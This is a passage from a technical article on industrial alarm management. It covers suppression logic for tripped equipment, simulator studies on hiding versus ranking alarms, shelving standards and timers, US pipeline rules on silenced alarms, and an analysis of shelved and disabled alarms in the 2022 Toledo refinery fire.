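The logic starts suppressing alarms when at least two of three conditions are met: the breaker is open, the motor current is near zero, and the shaft speed is near zero. The breaker and current signals change within about a second, while the shaft may take a minute to stop. The flow also falls quickly, so the low-flow alarm needs an on-delay of a few seconds to keep it from sounding before suppression begins.

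The operator then sees the cause of the compressor trip (high vibration), the number of hidden alarms, and a link to the list. In a forum post titled *ALMGRP_ALM and COMMON_ALM in flood suppression module redundant?*, an engineer describes writing help text to tell operators that the system has suppressed multiple alarms and ask them to check whether any are relevant. This is honest, but it leaves part of the sorting to operators who are already busy. It would help to mark any hidden alarm whose reading has gone further than a normal trip would take it.

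After the motor restarts, the logic restores each suppressed alarm once its reading returns to the normal range. Restoring them all immediately would cause a second flood, because flow and pressure take a minute or two to build up. But if a reading never recovered, this rule alone would hide its alarm indefinitely, just when the operator needs it. A timer therefore restores all remaining alarms three minutes after the restart. If the flow is still low then, the low-flow alarm sounds and alerts the operator to a real problem.

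The operator can also end the suppression early. If the compressor stays down for repairs, its low-flow alarm remains hidden because the machine is off. A work procedure covers any instruments that technicians disconnect.

### When the logic gets the plant's state wrong

Suppose an engineer had simplified this design to use only the breaker signal. A contact in the breaker then fails, and the signal changes to "open" while the compressor is running. The control system suppresses the low-flow, low-pressure and oil alarms, although all of them are still needed. The operator gets a "compressor tripped" alarm, sees that the machine is still running, and may reasonably attribute the alarm to a bad signal. If the compressor then loses oil pressure, nothing on the main display will reveal it, and the operator must open the list of suppressed alarms to see the alarm.

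Requiring two signals out of three greatly reduces this risk. If each signal is wrong one time in a hundred, at least two of the three will be wrong at once about one time in 3,400. As with the delay, this assumes that the errors are independent. Three signals that share a power supply or an input card can all fail together, and the extra two then add almost no protection.

The designer can also choose how the logic fails. If a signal is missing, or still disagrees with the others after the shaft has had time to stop, the safer response is to restore the alarms and report the problem. At worst, the operator gets an unnecessary flood of alarms, which is unpleasant but can be seen.

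Motor current and shaft speed are better evidence that a machine has stopped than the stop command, because they are measured on the machine itself. Suppressing alarms as soon as the system sends the command would repeat the mistake of the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position.

A second fault during a real trip is harder to handle. After a normal stop, the compressor's pressure might settle at 20 bar, well below the 60 bar alarm setpoint used while it is running. If a pipe is leaking, the pressure also falls past 60 bar but continues down to 5. The logic correctly detects that the compressor has stopped, but it hides the low-pressure alarm in both cases. To catch the leak, engineers need a second setpoint for the stopped state, perhaps at 15 bar. ISA's report covers changing setpoints with the plant's state, and it treats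 a trip that does not proceed normally as a separate application.

Operators sometimes need to notice that an expected alarm hasn't appeared. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000) describes logic that sounds an alarm when an expected event doesn't happen, for example when the control rods aren't all fully inserted within a set time after a reactor shutdown. Operators also do some of this checking themselves. One told the researchers that after a reactor trip he used many of the alarms to confirm that everything had happened as it should. If the system hides expected alarms, operators can't use them this way, so the logic has to do the checking instead, and it becomes more complicated with each check added.

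### What happened in the simulators

O'Hara and colleagues also ran the most careful comparison of hiding alarms with ranking them, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They ran it at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway with a full simulator of a nuclear plant. Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa power station in Finland worked in six crews of two. Each crew completed 16 scenarios, using each of eight versions of the alarm system once in an easier scenario and once in a harder one, for a total of 96 trials. The scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included a turbine trip, a small coolant leak and a broken steam generator tube.

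The versions differed in how the screens showed alarms and in how many alarms the logic picked out as unimportant. The moderate level picked out alarms that only reported status, didn't apply to the plant's current state, or lasted just a moment, which cut the number of alarms by about half. The strong level also picked out high alarms where a high-high alarm was active, and alarms that followed from a known cause, for a total cut of about three-quarters.

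Four of the eight versions, covering 48 trials, directly tested hiding or ranking alarms. Two suppressed the unimportant alarms but let operators call them up on request. The other two moved the same alarms to separate screens without a sound, which the researchers called dynamic prioritization. The researchers measured how the plant behaved, how closely operators followed an expert's plan, how heavy they found the workload, and how well they understood the situation. To test that understanding, the researchers stopped each scenario three times, blanked the screens and asked questions about the plant.

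All six crews detected the faults and handled them effectively. The choice of alarm system had no significant effect on how the plant behaved, and there was no clear winner between hiding and ranking:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Following the expert's plan | Better with strong than with moderate reduction |
| Workload, moderate reduction | 37 with hiding, 39 with ranking |
| Workload, strong reduction | 41 with hiding, 37 with ranking |
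| Understanding early in a scenario | Better with hiding |
| Understanding late in a scenario | Better with ranking |
| Operators' preference | 10 of 12 preferred hiding |

The differences in workload are small. Some of the results are probably accidental, because the study made many comparisons and accepted a one-in-ten chance of error in each. The benefit of strong reduction is also doubtful because, in the separate comparison that included a system with no reduction, crews did no worse with that system than with the others. The researchers found this puzzling.

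The effect on operators' understanding was small but deserves attention. Hiding alarms seemed to help at the start, when operators were finding out what had happened, and to hurt later, when more alarms were hidden and the plant's condition had changed. The NRC report argues that operators probably still knew what was critical, since their other scores didn't suffer. That may be right, but all the disturbances these crews handled ended well.

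All 12 operators liked the system without reduction least, and 10 liked the strongest reduction best. They said the extra list seldom contained anything useful and could distract them, and that someone might read the wrong list by mistake. But they didn't want the hidden alarms removed altogether. One favoured maximum reduction only on the assumption that the logic was 100% correct. Others worried that the reduction might remove something important, although the operators named no important information that it had removed in the 16 scenarios.

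The researchers think the effects were modest because all the versions were well designed and the control room offered plenty of other information. When the alarm list filled up, operators switched to the fixed alarm tiles or to diagrams of the plant. One stopped looking at alarms as soon as he knew what the fault was. This is encouraging for modern control rooms, but an operator with fewer displays might depend more on the alarms. The experiment shows that skilled crews can work safely with good suppression. It didn't compare correct logic with logic that had the plant's state wrong, so it doesn't show how quickly crews would notice bad suppression.

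Earlier experiments, which the NRC report reviews, were less tidy and disagreed with one another:

- At Halden in 1982, inexperienced students diagnosed some faults more accurately with filtered alarm lists, but no faster. They were looking at still displays, not a running simulator.
- In a 1985 Halden study, seven crews of two worked through 12 scenarios. Removing half the alarms made little difference. Crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario and 51% of those that came late, and none of the alarm systems solved this.
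- Mitsubishi tested colour-coded ranking with nine crews of three in the late 1980s. It didn't help them find the first fault, but they found a second one sooner in three scenarios out of four.
- The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, tested 15 licensed operators around 1992. Hiding the alarms that normally follow a trip halved the number of unusual alarms they missed. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helped him understand events.

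The last two results are the best evidence that either method helps. Both concern the second, unexpected fault, which is what an operator is most likely to miss in a flood. But each study compared its method with a more ordinary alarm system, and neither compared hiding alarms with ranking them. The Mitsubishi system also used logic about plant states and causes to assign its colours, so its success isn't evidence for fixed priorities.

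The pipeline experiment with students also provides some support for ranking alarms. At the highest alarm rate, grouping alarms by priority improved the students' performance by about 40%, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*.

### Hiding or ranking

Mistakes in the logic are easier to find when it ranks alarms than when it hides them. An alarm wrongly given a low rank is still on a screen, where an alert operator may notice it, but to find one wrongly hidden, the operator has to suspect that something is missing and look for it. Ranking also preserves the order of events, which many of the Loviisa operators used to work out what had started a disturbance.

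This advantage shrinks in a real flood. In the last two hours before the Toledo fire, operators were unlikely to study the bottom of the alarm list. The Loviisa operators were already reluctant to scroll when they were busy. In practice, an alarm on the fourth page may be as well hidden as a suppressed one, and the operator still has to search through the other pages.

Even strong suppression may not end a flood. The strongest logic at Halden cut alarms by three-quarters. The same reduction at Toledo on the day of the fire would have lowered the average from about 42 alarms every ten minutes to about 11, which is still just above the usual threshold for a flood. The worst ten minutes would have brought 70 alarms instead of 281. The reduction might have been smaller, because the refinery had several faults that made one another worse, and suppression works best after a trip that engineers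 have planned for.

It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each alarm whether to hide it. The low-flow alarm on a stopped compressor is a good candidate, because the stop always causes low flow and several signals can confirm the stop. The high-pressure alarm upstream is a bad candidate, because the stop does not always cause high pressure and the operator may have to act on it. The system can lower that alarm's rank when something more urgent is happening, but should keep it on the screen. Hiding a highly managed alarm, which the site relies on to prevent a major accident, needs a stronger justification than that it usually comes on after a trip.

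The NRC's guidelines call for access to suppressed alarms and for logic simple enough that operators can judge the messages it produces. The Loviisa operators warned that if each person could choose the level of reduction during a disturbance, a colleague who didn't know the setting had changed could see a short list of alarms and think the plant was quiet.

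## How does shelving work, and what keeps a shelved alarm from being forgotten?

Suppression by design handles only the situations that engineers foresaw. They probably didn't foresee a loose wire that sets off a level alarm every minute on a Sunday afternoon, when nobody is on site to repair it. Shelving lets operators hide a single alarm like this for a time. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), which researchers at Halden wrote for the country's offshore regulator, calls shelving a "last resort" for nuisance alarms that the filters and suppression logic haven't removed.

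The danger of shelving an alarm is that people forget about it. While a faulty sensor sets off the alarm every minute, everyone knows about the fault. Once the operator shelves the alarm, it stops sounding, and a colleague who comes in an hour later may assume that it is working.

### Three states

Control systems differ in how they implement shelving, but OPC Foundation's *ShelvedStateMachineType* is an open specification that any manufacturer can follow. It describes shelving as a state machine, which is a set of states and the events that move an alarm from one to another. An alarm can be in one of three:

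- Unshelved: the alarm works normally.
- Timed shelving: the alarm stays hidden for a fixed time, however often it switches on and off.
- One-shot shelving: the alarm stays hidden until it next clears.

The operator can use timed or one-shot shelving for an alarm, switch between the two, or unshelve it early. The only automatic changes are that timed shelving ends when the time runs out and one-shot shelving ends when the measurement returns to normal.

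Timed shelving suits a chattering alarm, such as one caused by a loose wire. One-shot shelving would be useless there because it ends the first time the alarm clears, which would happen within seconds. One-shot shelving works better for an alarm that stays on, such as a low-level alarm on a tank that is out of use. When someone refills the tank, the level rises past the setpoint, the alarm clears and the shelving ends. The alarm is then ready for the next time the level drops, without anyone having to remember to unshelve it.

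If an operator applies one-shot shelving to an alarm that isn't active, it hides the alarm's entire next activation, which may signal a real emergency. One-shot shelving also ends only when the condition clears, even if the condition gets much worse first. With no time limit, it would have hidden the 72% alarm at Texas City until the explosion, because that alarm never cleared.

The specification therefore allows, but does not require, a maximum shelving time for each alarm. If a maximum is set, the system must refuse requests for a longer time, and it also uses the maximum to limit one-shot shelving. Without a maximum, the countdown for one-shot shelving starts from the largest number the system can hold, so in practice it never runs out. Engineers setting up shelving should check that every alarm has a maximum.

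When the time is up, the alarm is unshelved and goes back on the list if the measurement is still past the setpoint. If the measurement is normal, the operator notices nothing. Under EEMUA's definition, which the OPC Foundation quotes, a shelved alarm "will not re-annunciate until un-shelved", which implies that it can sound again afterwards. A site should test whether it does on its own console, because an alarm that returns silently, halfway down a long list, is easy to miss.

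If the control system restarts while an alarm is shelved, it should recover the alarm's state. If it can't tell whether the alarm was shelved, it has to treat it as unshelved. At worst, operators again see nuisance alarms that they had already shelved.

### Out of service, and the older ways to silence an alarm

Shelving is meant to last hours, so when a sensor needs repair, staff instead take its alarm out of service, which involves more paperwork. According to a Siemens white paper summarising the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2, the procedure has to cover the reason, any interim alarm (a temporary substitute, such as one on a neighbouring sensor), special handling, and the tests needed before the alarm goes back into use. The system must be able to list every alarm that is out of service, and staff should go through the list before restarting equipment. The list matters even more here than it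 does for shelving, because an out-of-service alarm normally stays that way until somebody restores it.

Operators without a shelving function can use cruder methods, such as moving an alarm's setpoint out of reach. Siemens gives the example of a limit changed from 10.0 to 99.99. The alarm still looks switched on and doesn't appear on any list of suppressed alarms. Since the measurement never reaches the new setpoint, the alarm log doesn't record that it passed the old one.

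Another method is to disable the alarm, but this loses the record of when it switches on and off. The system can keep recording this while an alarm is shelved, so an investigator can later find out what the operator would have seen. The OPC Foundation notes that the alarm model in ISA-18.2 doesn't include disabling.

Neither method ends automatically. Someone has to compare the control system with the master alarm database to find the altered setpoint. Operators are still tempted to use both methods where shelving is slow or tightly restricted, so a site that adds a safeguard to shelving should consider whether operators will tolerate it on a night shift.

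Products can also use the standards' terms differently. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression* describes a current control system that uses all three terms. Its shelving is conventional and ends on a timer. But its out-of-service mode still produces alerts, marks them as maintenance and leaves them out of the performance figures. Its "suppression by design" setting stops alerts from being generated at all, for use during commissioning or planned maintenance. That is closer to disabling an alarm than to the logic that hides low-flow alarms after a pump stops. An engineer who knows the terms only from ISA-18.2 could easily misjudge which alarms are still working.

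### Requirements and recommendations

The 2022 edition of IEC 62682, which follows changes in ISA's 2016 text, lists shelving requirements and recommendations under separate headings. In the table below, the ISA-18.2 entries come from Siemens' summary, and the EEMUA target comes from a comparison by IChemE (2021).

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Shelving ends by itself | Part of the definition in ISA-18.2; optional in the Norwegian guidance |
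| List of all shelved alarms | Required by ISA-18.2 |
| Record of each shelving | Required by IEC 62682; the Norwegian guidance recommends recording the person, reason and expected duration |
| Limits on who may shelve | Recommended in the Norwegian guidance, with special authorisation for critical alarms |
| Highly managed alarms | Separate rules in IEC 62682 |
| Shift change | Separate clause in IEC 62682 on procedures and alarm review |
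| Fewer than 30 alarms shelved | Target in EEMUA 191 |
| Reason, interim alarm and tests for an alarm out of service | Required by ISA-18.2 |
| Check of the out-of-service list before restarting equipment | Recommended by Siemens |

The time limit has become more important. In 2001 the Norwegian guidance said only that shelving "could be time limited". In 2009 ISA-18.2 defined shelving as suppression with controls, such as a time limit, that bring the alarm back. By that definition, an operator who suppresses an alarm isn't shelving it if nothing will end the suppression automatically.

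The documents disagree about whether plant diagrams should show that an alarm is shelved. Siemens advises clearing a shelved alarm from the diagrams as well as from the alarm list, and its summary of ISA-18.2 lists a colour or symbol for shelved alarms as optional. The Norwegian guidance calls for a symbol next to the equipment, less conspicuous than an ordinary alarm. The Norwegian approach seems better, because an operator about to fill a tank will look at the tank on the diagram and may have no reason to open the list of shelved alarms.

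Siemens' control system has an icon that lights up only when hidden alarms exist. This works well on a console where shelving is rare. If a few alarms are always shelved, the icon stays lit, and operators can't tell from it that someone shelved another alarm an hour ago.

Even a plant within EEMUA's target could have too many shelved alarms to review carefully at shift change. If 29 alarms are shelved and two operators discuss each one for half a minute, the review takes almost 15 minutes, so they would probably skim the list. According to Siemens, more than half of the standing alarms in many control rooms come from motors that aren't running. Logic based on the motor's state could hide those alarms automatically and make the list much shorter.

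In WinCC OA, the permission that lets a user acknowledge alarms also lets them shelve alarms, suppress them or take them out of service, unless the site adds a control of its own. The system logs every such action with the user's name.

A record of who shelved an alarm is more useful if it also includes the reason. The OPC specification requires systems that support auditing to record every request to shelve or unshelve an alarm, but support for adding a comment to those requests is optional. A manufacturer can therefore follow the specification without giving operators anywhere to write "loose wire, repair on Monday". Siemens offers a field for the reason and presents it as a way to meet the traceability requirements in IEC 62682.

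### One faulty sensor

In this variation on the earlier example, the 10-metre tank has a high-level alarm at 8.5 metres but no automatic shut-off, and shifts change at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. On Sunday afternoon a loose connection makes the level reading jump to the top of its range and back, and the alarm sounds 12 times in ten minutes. A colleague outside reads the gauge on the tank and reports a steady 5 metres. No technician is available until Monday, so the operator shelves the alarm for eight hours.

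| Time | What happens | Safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The system checks the operator's rights, the alarm's class and the time requested | Access rights and maximum time | Anyone could hide any alarm for as long as they liked |
| 2:01 p.m. | The operator enters "signal jumping, level checked at tank" and requests a repair | Recorded reason | The next operator can't tell a broken sensor from a habit, and nobody may fix it |
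| 2:05 p.m. | The colleague agrees to read the gauge every half hour | Interim safeguard | The tank has no reliable high-level warning |
| 6:00 p.m. | The two board operators go through the shelved alarms together | List and shift-change review | The night operator assumes that the alarm works |
| 10:00 p.m. | The time runs out, and the alarm starts sounding again | Automatic expiry | The alarm stays hidden until somebody happens to look |
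| 10:05 p.m. | The night shift takes the alarm out of service and keeps up the gauge readings | Work permit and interim safeguard | The operator shelves the alarm again, and perhaps again on Monday |
| Monday, 9:00 a.m. | A technician repairs the connection, tests the alarm with a real rise in level and restores it | Test before return to service | A second fault could leave a dead alarm that everyone trusts |

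The interim check at 2:05 p.m. is based on the rules for out-of-service alarms. Starting the check immediately makes sense because the sensor is as unreliable in the first eight hours as it is later.

Suppose the night shift starts filling the tank at 7:00 p.m. The level rises from 5 metres at 5 centimetres a minute, so it passes 8.5 metres at 8:10 p.m. and the tank overflows at 8:40 p.m. The shelving doesn't expire until 10:00 p.m., 80 minutes after the spill begins, so the timer won't prevent the spill if the safeguards at 2:05 p.m. and 6:00 p.m. have both failed.

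The shift-change review is the easiest way to prevent this. A night operator who knows about the sensor can delay the transfer or have somebody watch the gauge. Siemens points out that the incoming operator at Texas City received a three-line logbook entry. In the tank example, an entry that short would have been enough if it had mentioned the level alarm.

Unshelving the alarm before the fill wouldn't solve the problem, because it would start chattering again and the operator couldn't tell the real alarm at 8:10 p.m. from the dozens of false ones before it. Most of the protection was lost when the wire came loose. Shelving the alarm also removed the noise that kept reminding people of the fault, so the written reason, the list and the conversation at shift change have to remind them instead.

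### A hazard faster than the timer

If the sensor works, the protection a timer gives depends on when the level passes the setpoint. Suppose an operator shelved the same alarm because ripples were setting it off, and the level is equally likely to rise past the setpoint at any moment during the shelving. The operator has 25 minutes after that moment to prevent an overflow, so the alarm comes back in time only if the level passes the setpoint in the last 25 minutes of the shelving.

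For an eight-hour shelving, that is 25 minutes out of 480, or about 5%. It is 21% for a two-hour shelving and 42% for a one-hour shelving. Only a shelving of 25 minutes or less would always end in time, and even that would use up some or all of the operator's margin.

Choosing the maximum shelving time separately for each alarm, as the OPC specification permits, is more practical than setting one short limit for all of them. With a 25-minute limit, an operator would have to shelve an alarm 20 times to get through eight hours. Many would move the setpoint instead, and the plant would lose the timer, the list and the record. An alarm on a slow-moving storage temperature might allow a whole shift. One that needs a response within minutes should have a very short maximum, or operators should be unable to shelve it until somebody has set up an interim safeguard.

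Shelving also does little against a flood, although Siemens lists it as a way for operators to hide insignificant alarms during an upset. When an alarm arrives every few seconds, operators can't select each one, choose a time and type a reason. They would also have to decide which alarms are insignificant before they had worked out what was wrong.

Some designers have proposed a "silent control room" button that mutes or reduces all alarms for a limited time during a severe upset. The Norwegian guidance recommends against it because it could hide the faults that made the alarm system unusable. If a plant installs one anyway, the guidance calls for strict procedures and says safety-critical alarms must still sound.

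### Shelving the same alarm again

An operator can hide an alarm indefinitely without breaking the time limit by shelving it for eight hours, three times a day. Each shelving has a name, a reason and an end time, but after a week the reason may be "as before", and the crew thinks of the alarm as always shelved.

Under the OPC specification, a system may refuse to restart a shelving timer that is already running. The operator can still extend the shelving by unshelving the alarm and shelving it again, or by switching from timed to one-shot shelving and back. A control system could block these routes too, but a timer can't detect that an operator has waited for the alarm to return before shelving it again.

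Shelving records can show which alarms operators shelve repeatedly, if somebody reads them. The Norwegian guidance suggests looking for these alarms, because frequent shelving is a sign of a nuisance alarm that needs fixing. Ordinary alarm figures don't show this because they leave out shelved alarms. To make someone explain why the repair hasn't been done, a site could also require a supervisor's approval for the third shelving in a row, or move the alarm to out of service, where it needs a work order and an interim safeguard.

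Timers can also create a small flood. If an operator comes on at 6 a.m. and shelves 20 alarms for 12 hours each, they all expire at 6 p.m., and any whose conditions persist return together during the next shift change. If all 20 return, that is double the usual threshold for a flood, and the incoming operator can restore quiet most quickly by shelving them all again. Staggering the end times would help, but a console that needs 20 shelved alarms every day should have its alarms reviewed.

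### A monthly check required by law

American pipeline companies have a legal duty to look for silenced alarms. The rules come from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), and PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) covers both of them: section 192.631 for gas pipelines and section 195.446 for hazardous liquids such as oil. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Remaining Items of Concern* gives a single outline for the two, with alarm management in paragraph (e) of each. (In these rules "operator" means the company, and the person at the console is a "controller".)

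The text of the liquids rule, as it stood in August 2026, is in eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*. At least once each calendar month, the company has to identify points affecting safety where any of these things has happened:

- The control system has stopped reading the point, which the rule calls being "off scan".
- Somebody has inhibited its alarms.
- It has produced false alarms.
- Somebody has replaced its reading with a forced or manual value.

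The sentence ends with the words "for periods of time exceeding that required for associated maintenance or operating activities". It is usually read to mean that the company must look for alarms that have stayed inhibited longer than the work required. But grammatically the phrase may apply only to forced and manual values, and it fits badly with false alarms, which no maintenance job requires. If it applies only to those values, the company must identify every safety point whose alarms anyone has inhibited, however briefly. A cautious company would list all of these points and note where alarms had stayed inhibited longer than the work required.

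The pipeline rule applies the term "inhibited" to alarms, but in the Norwegian guidance an inhibit blocks an automatic shutdown while the alarm stays visible. A company that works in both countries could end up with two lists under the same name, one of silenced alarms and one of blocked shutdowns.

The rule also requires several of the other safeguards. Companies must record shift changes and any handover of responsibility between controllers, and have a procedure for what information the controllers exchange. They must correct the deficiencies that the monthly check finds and keep records for inspectors. They must also verify safety-related setpoints whenever someone calibrates or changes the instrument, and at least once each calendar year. That should catch an alarm silenced by moving its setpoint, though it may take up to 15 months.

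The monthly check can also be slow to find a forgotten alarm. The rule sets a maximum interval of 15 months for the yearly checks, but for the monthly one it requires only a check in each calendar month. A company could comply by checking on 1 July and then on 31 August, so if somebody inhibited an alarm on 2 July and forgot it, the company might not find it for 60 days. If the control system displays a running list of silenced alarms, staff can check it at every shift change instead.

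## Where did shelved, disabled or disconnected alarms hide a danger?

On 20 September 2022, a board operator at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, shelved two high-level alarms on a tower. The tower overflowed three minutes later, and a fire killed two workers 40 minutes after the shelving. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recorded the minute when the alarms were shelved but did not include the shelving in its findings, and it is debatable how much difference the shelving made.

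### Before the valve opened

In the refinery's Crude 1 unit, which distils crude oil, vapour from the top of the main tower condenses in an overhead drum. Naphtha, a light liquid similar to petrol, collects there above a layer of water. During maintenance that summer, the refinery had replaced the gauge for the water layer. Water would now start spilling into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69%, instead of 100% with the old gauge, and nobody had told the operators.

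On the evening of 19 September the reading climbed to 69% and stayed there, while water flowed out with the naphtha. An alarm set at 80%, for example, would not have sounded all night. The water upset the units downstream. Relief valves opened the next morning and shook the pipework, and at 8:12 a.m. a small drain line broke off. The leaking naphtha didn't ignite, but operators had to make an emergency shutdown of the naphtha treatment unit, and they also bypassed the neighbouring Coker Gas Plant.

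The bypass left an open path from a tower in the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, which feeds the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally contains only gas. At 1:30 p.m. the day shift closed a valve at the bottom of the same tower. The night shift's board operators didn't know the valve was closed when they took over, and CSB notes that a board operator's shift log was missing that day.

Crude 1 was still running, with only one place left to send its naphtha. Shortly before 5 p.m., the night shift cut off the supply of light crude oil to reduce naphtha production. But the abrupt change sent a surge of vapour up the main tower, and the overhead drum went from 65% to 89% full in less than two minutes. The operators feared that liquid would reach a compressor and shut down another unit, and one of them found another place to send the naphtha.

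### From the valve to the fire

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 p.m. | A board operator opens a valve that sends naphtha from the overhead drum to the gas plant tower |
| 5:45 | The level in the tower begins to rise |
| 5:53 | Two high-level alarms sound, one from the tower's level controller and one from an independent transmitter |
| 6:06 | A board operator shelves both |
| 6:09 | Naphtha starts to overflow from the tower into the fuel gas drum |
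| 6:10 | High-level alarms sound for the drum |
| 6:14 | An alarm sounds for high differential pressure in the tower |
| 6:17 | Workers outside start draining the drum |
| 6:20 | A furnace gives off black smoke, a sign that naphtha has reached it |
| 6:30 | A gas detector near the drum passes its alarm limit |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 | A board operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve |

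The workers outside may not have been able to drain the drum as fast as naphtha was flowing in, even using both drains. BP estimated that the drum could drain about 9,800 barrels a day to the flare system and another 15,600 to a sewer, or 25,400 in total. The incoming flow had exceeded its meter's maximum of 18,700 barrels a day, and the refinery's later owner estimated that the open valve could pass 30,000.

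Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, stayed at the drum to finish draining it. They opened two small valves that let liquid out onto the ground, then removed a metal cover from a larger one. Others at the refinery took the liquid for a mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas, and CSB thinks the brothers may have too. The board operators knew they had sent naphtha to the gas plant, but the people outside didn't. Nobody in the control room appears to have known that the brothers were releasing liquid onto the ground.

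### Why shelving could look sensible

The operator's reason for shelving the alarms isn't on record. A board operator later told investigators that they had opened the valve because the gas plant was out of use and the drum beyond its tower was only about 36% full, so they could store naphtha there. After that decision, the operator may have shelved the alarms because they expected the tower level to be high as the naphtha arrived.

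The console also had two alarms for the same condition, and it was receiving at least 48 alarms every ten minutes. Shelving was one of the few ways to shorten the alarm list. The two alarms looked like nuisance alarms because the operator already knew about the condition and had caused it on purpose.

But the plan was for naphtha to pass through the tower and collect in the drum beyond it, which it couldn't do with the valve at the bottom closed. A tower that keeps filling has a blocked or inadequate outlet, so the alarms were the first sign that the plan wasn't working. The operators could have noticed this by checking whether the drum was filling. The Texas City crew made a similar mistake in 2005, when they tolerated a high-level alarm because they had filled the tower on purpose.

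The plan had another weakness, because the drum beyond the tower would have filled in less than 20 minutes even with the valve open. The drum had a capacity of between 14,000 and 16,000 gallons and was 36% full, which left room for roughly 9,000 to 10,000 more. Naphtha was arriving at 18,700 barrels a day or more, or at least 545 gallons a minute, and the unit that normally emptied the drum was shut down. CSB also concluded that the tower would probably have overflowed with the valve open, only more slowly.

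### The alarms that operators were allowed to shelve

The refinery's own hazard studies had listed three kinds of protection against the tower overflowing into the fuel gas system. Relief valves protected the tower against high pressure and automatic shutdowns protected the furnaces, but CSB points out that neither would stop an overflow. The only other protection listed was an operator responding to alarms on the tower. At 6:06 p.m. an operator shelved two of those alarms.

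An early design for the gas plant included logic to close the naphtha valve automatically when an independent transmitter measured a high level in the tower. The design team deleted this logic in September 2016, before the plant was built. A project document called the automatic closure "good design" but noted that the hazard analysis required only a relief valve. The earlier hazard studies didn't cover the possibility that naphtha might leave the tower sideways, through the bypass, before it reached the top.

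Operators at Toledo could shelve alarms for up to 12 hours, though some alarms had a shorter limit and others couldn't be shelved at all. The tower's high-level alarms evidently could be shelved, even though the hazard studies relied on them. Control engineers often set shelving permissions while safety teams write the hazard studies, so a plant can easily end up with a mismatch like this. Comparing the shelving permissions with the alarms that the hazard studies rely on would reveal it before an accident.

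The operator shelved the tower's high-level alarms 13 minutes after they activated, and the tower overflowed at 16 minutes. A shorter time limit on shelving would not have brought the alarms back before the overflow unless it was three minutes or less.

### Did the shelving change the outcome?

It probably changed little. The alarms had already been active for 13 minutes without anyone closing the valve. At 48 alarms every ten minutes, more than 60 others had arrived in that time, so the two alarms would have been far from the top of a list sorted by time. They were also unlikely to sound again, because the level stayed high.

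The opposing argument is that the alarms could still have helped after the overflow. From 6:10 p.m. the operators had to work out why a drum meant for gas was full of liquid. They had ten minutes before the naphtha reached a furnace, more than 20 before anyone released it onto the ground, and 36 before it caught fire. Two lines on the active alarm list showing that the gas plant tower was full would have pointed them to the source, and so to the valve they needed to close.

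Other clues remained after the shelving. The differential pressure alarm at 6:14 came from the same tower, and another alarm reported a high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, which nearly explained the problem. If operators overlooked these alarms, they might well have overlooked two more.

The shelving may matter more as a missed opportunity to prevent the overflow. An operator had to find and select the alarms to shelve them, so at 6:06, three minutes before the overflow, someone was briefly paying attention to the tower and could have closed the valve from the console. That would have been a good time for the control system to display the recorded consequence ("naphtha may overflow into the fuel gas drum"), before accepting the request. If the operator had only needed to enter a reason, it might have been "filling tower on purpose", which was true and would not have prevented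 the overflow.

### A gas alarm that software kept switched off

The gas detector near the fuel gas drum measured vapour as a percentage of the lowest concentration that can burn. It read 2.8% at 6:29 p.m., passed its alarm limit of 10% a minute later, and reached 100% at 6:39, seven minutes before the fire. A horn and lights went off beside the drum, but there was no alarm in the control room.

The alarm was disabled because of a mistake in software that, like Irving Oil's, enforces the approved alarm settings. The software had this alarm set to "disabled", so if an engineer had noticed the problem and switched the alarm on at the console, the software would probably have turned it off again at its next correction. CSB describes the disabling as inadvertent.

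This alarm was harder to notice than a shelved one because it had no time limit, and the approved settings would have matched those in the live system. Even a test with real gas could have missed the fault, since a technician at the detector would have heard the horn and might have concluded that everything worked. Someone also had to check whether the alarm had reached the control room console.

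The gas reading did appear on the console, but an operator would have had to look for it. The horn could be heard in the background of a radio call at 6:40 p.m., though there's no sign that anyone in the control room recognized it.

The alarm might have saved the two men. It would have given the control room 16 minutes' warning of flammable vapour beside a drum where people were working, and the sensible response was simply to tell everyone to leave. That makes it more useful than most of the alarms on the screen. But people near the drum already had a horn, and one witness saw and smelled the vapour. The alarm would also have arrived at 6:30 p.m., in the same minute that another alarm sounded 22 times.

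### The alarm that sounded 22 times

The alarm that sounded so often at 6:30 p.m. signaled high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. Its meter was in a pipe that normally carried only gas. Nobody in the control room is known to have acted on the alarm, and the naphtha valve stayed open for another 34 minutes.

Unlike the two shelved alarms, this one had not been suppressed and reached the operators in full. A deadband or a delay could have turned the 22 alarms into one or two, and CSB concluded that wider use of both would have made the flood more manageable. A single steady line might have been easier to read than one that kept reappearing, but operators would still have had to pick it out from hundreds of others.

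Another alarm at the drum failed because of the liquid's density. The drum had two level instruments. One used radar, and its high-high alarm worked. The other calculated the level from the liquid's pressure, assuming the liquid was amine and water with a density of 0.998. The naphtha's density was about 0.67, so a column of naphtha filling the whole measuring range would read only 67% (0.67 ÷ 0.998). The reading did stop at about 67%, below the level that would set off this instrument's high-high alarm.

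When workers then opened a small valve at that instrument to drain the drum faster, its reading fell to zero, so the drum seemed to be emptying when it was still full. Technicians at Texas City had also set up a level gauge for the wrong density, and that gauge was the main source of information about the level there. At Toledo the radar instrument showed the correct level, so the fault did less harm.

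### What CSB concluded and what it only recorded

The CSB lists the alarm system among the contributing causes because the system flooded the operators with alarms, "resulting in poor decision making". It considers the immediate cause to be the release of naphtha from the drum onto the ground.

None of its 37 findings mentions the shelving or the disabled gas alarm, and none of its seven recommendations deals with either. The gas alarm appears only in the account of the accident and in the timeline. The shelving comes up in three places:

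- The timeline gives the time and says which alarms the operator shelved.
- A passage on ways of reducing alarm floods lists shelving as a technique the refinery was already using.
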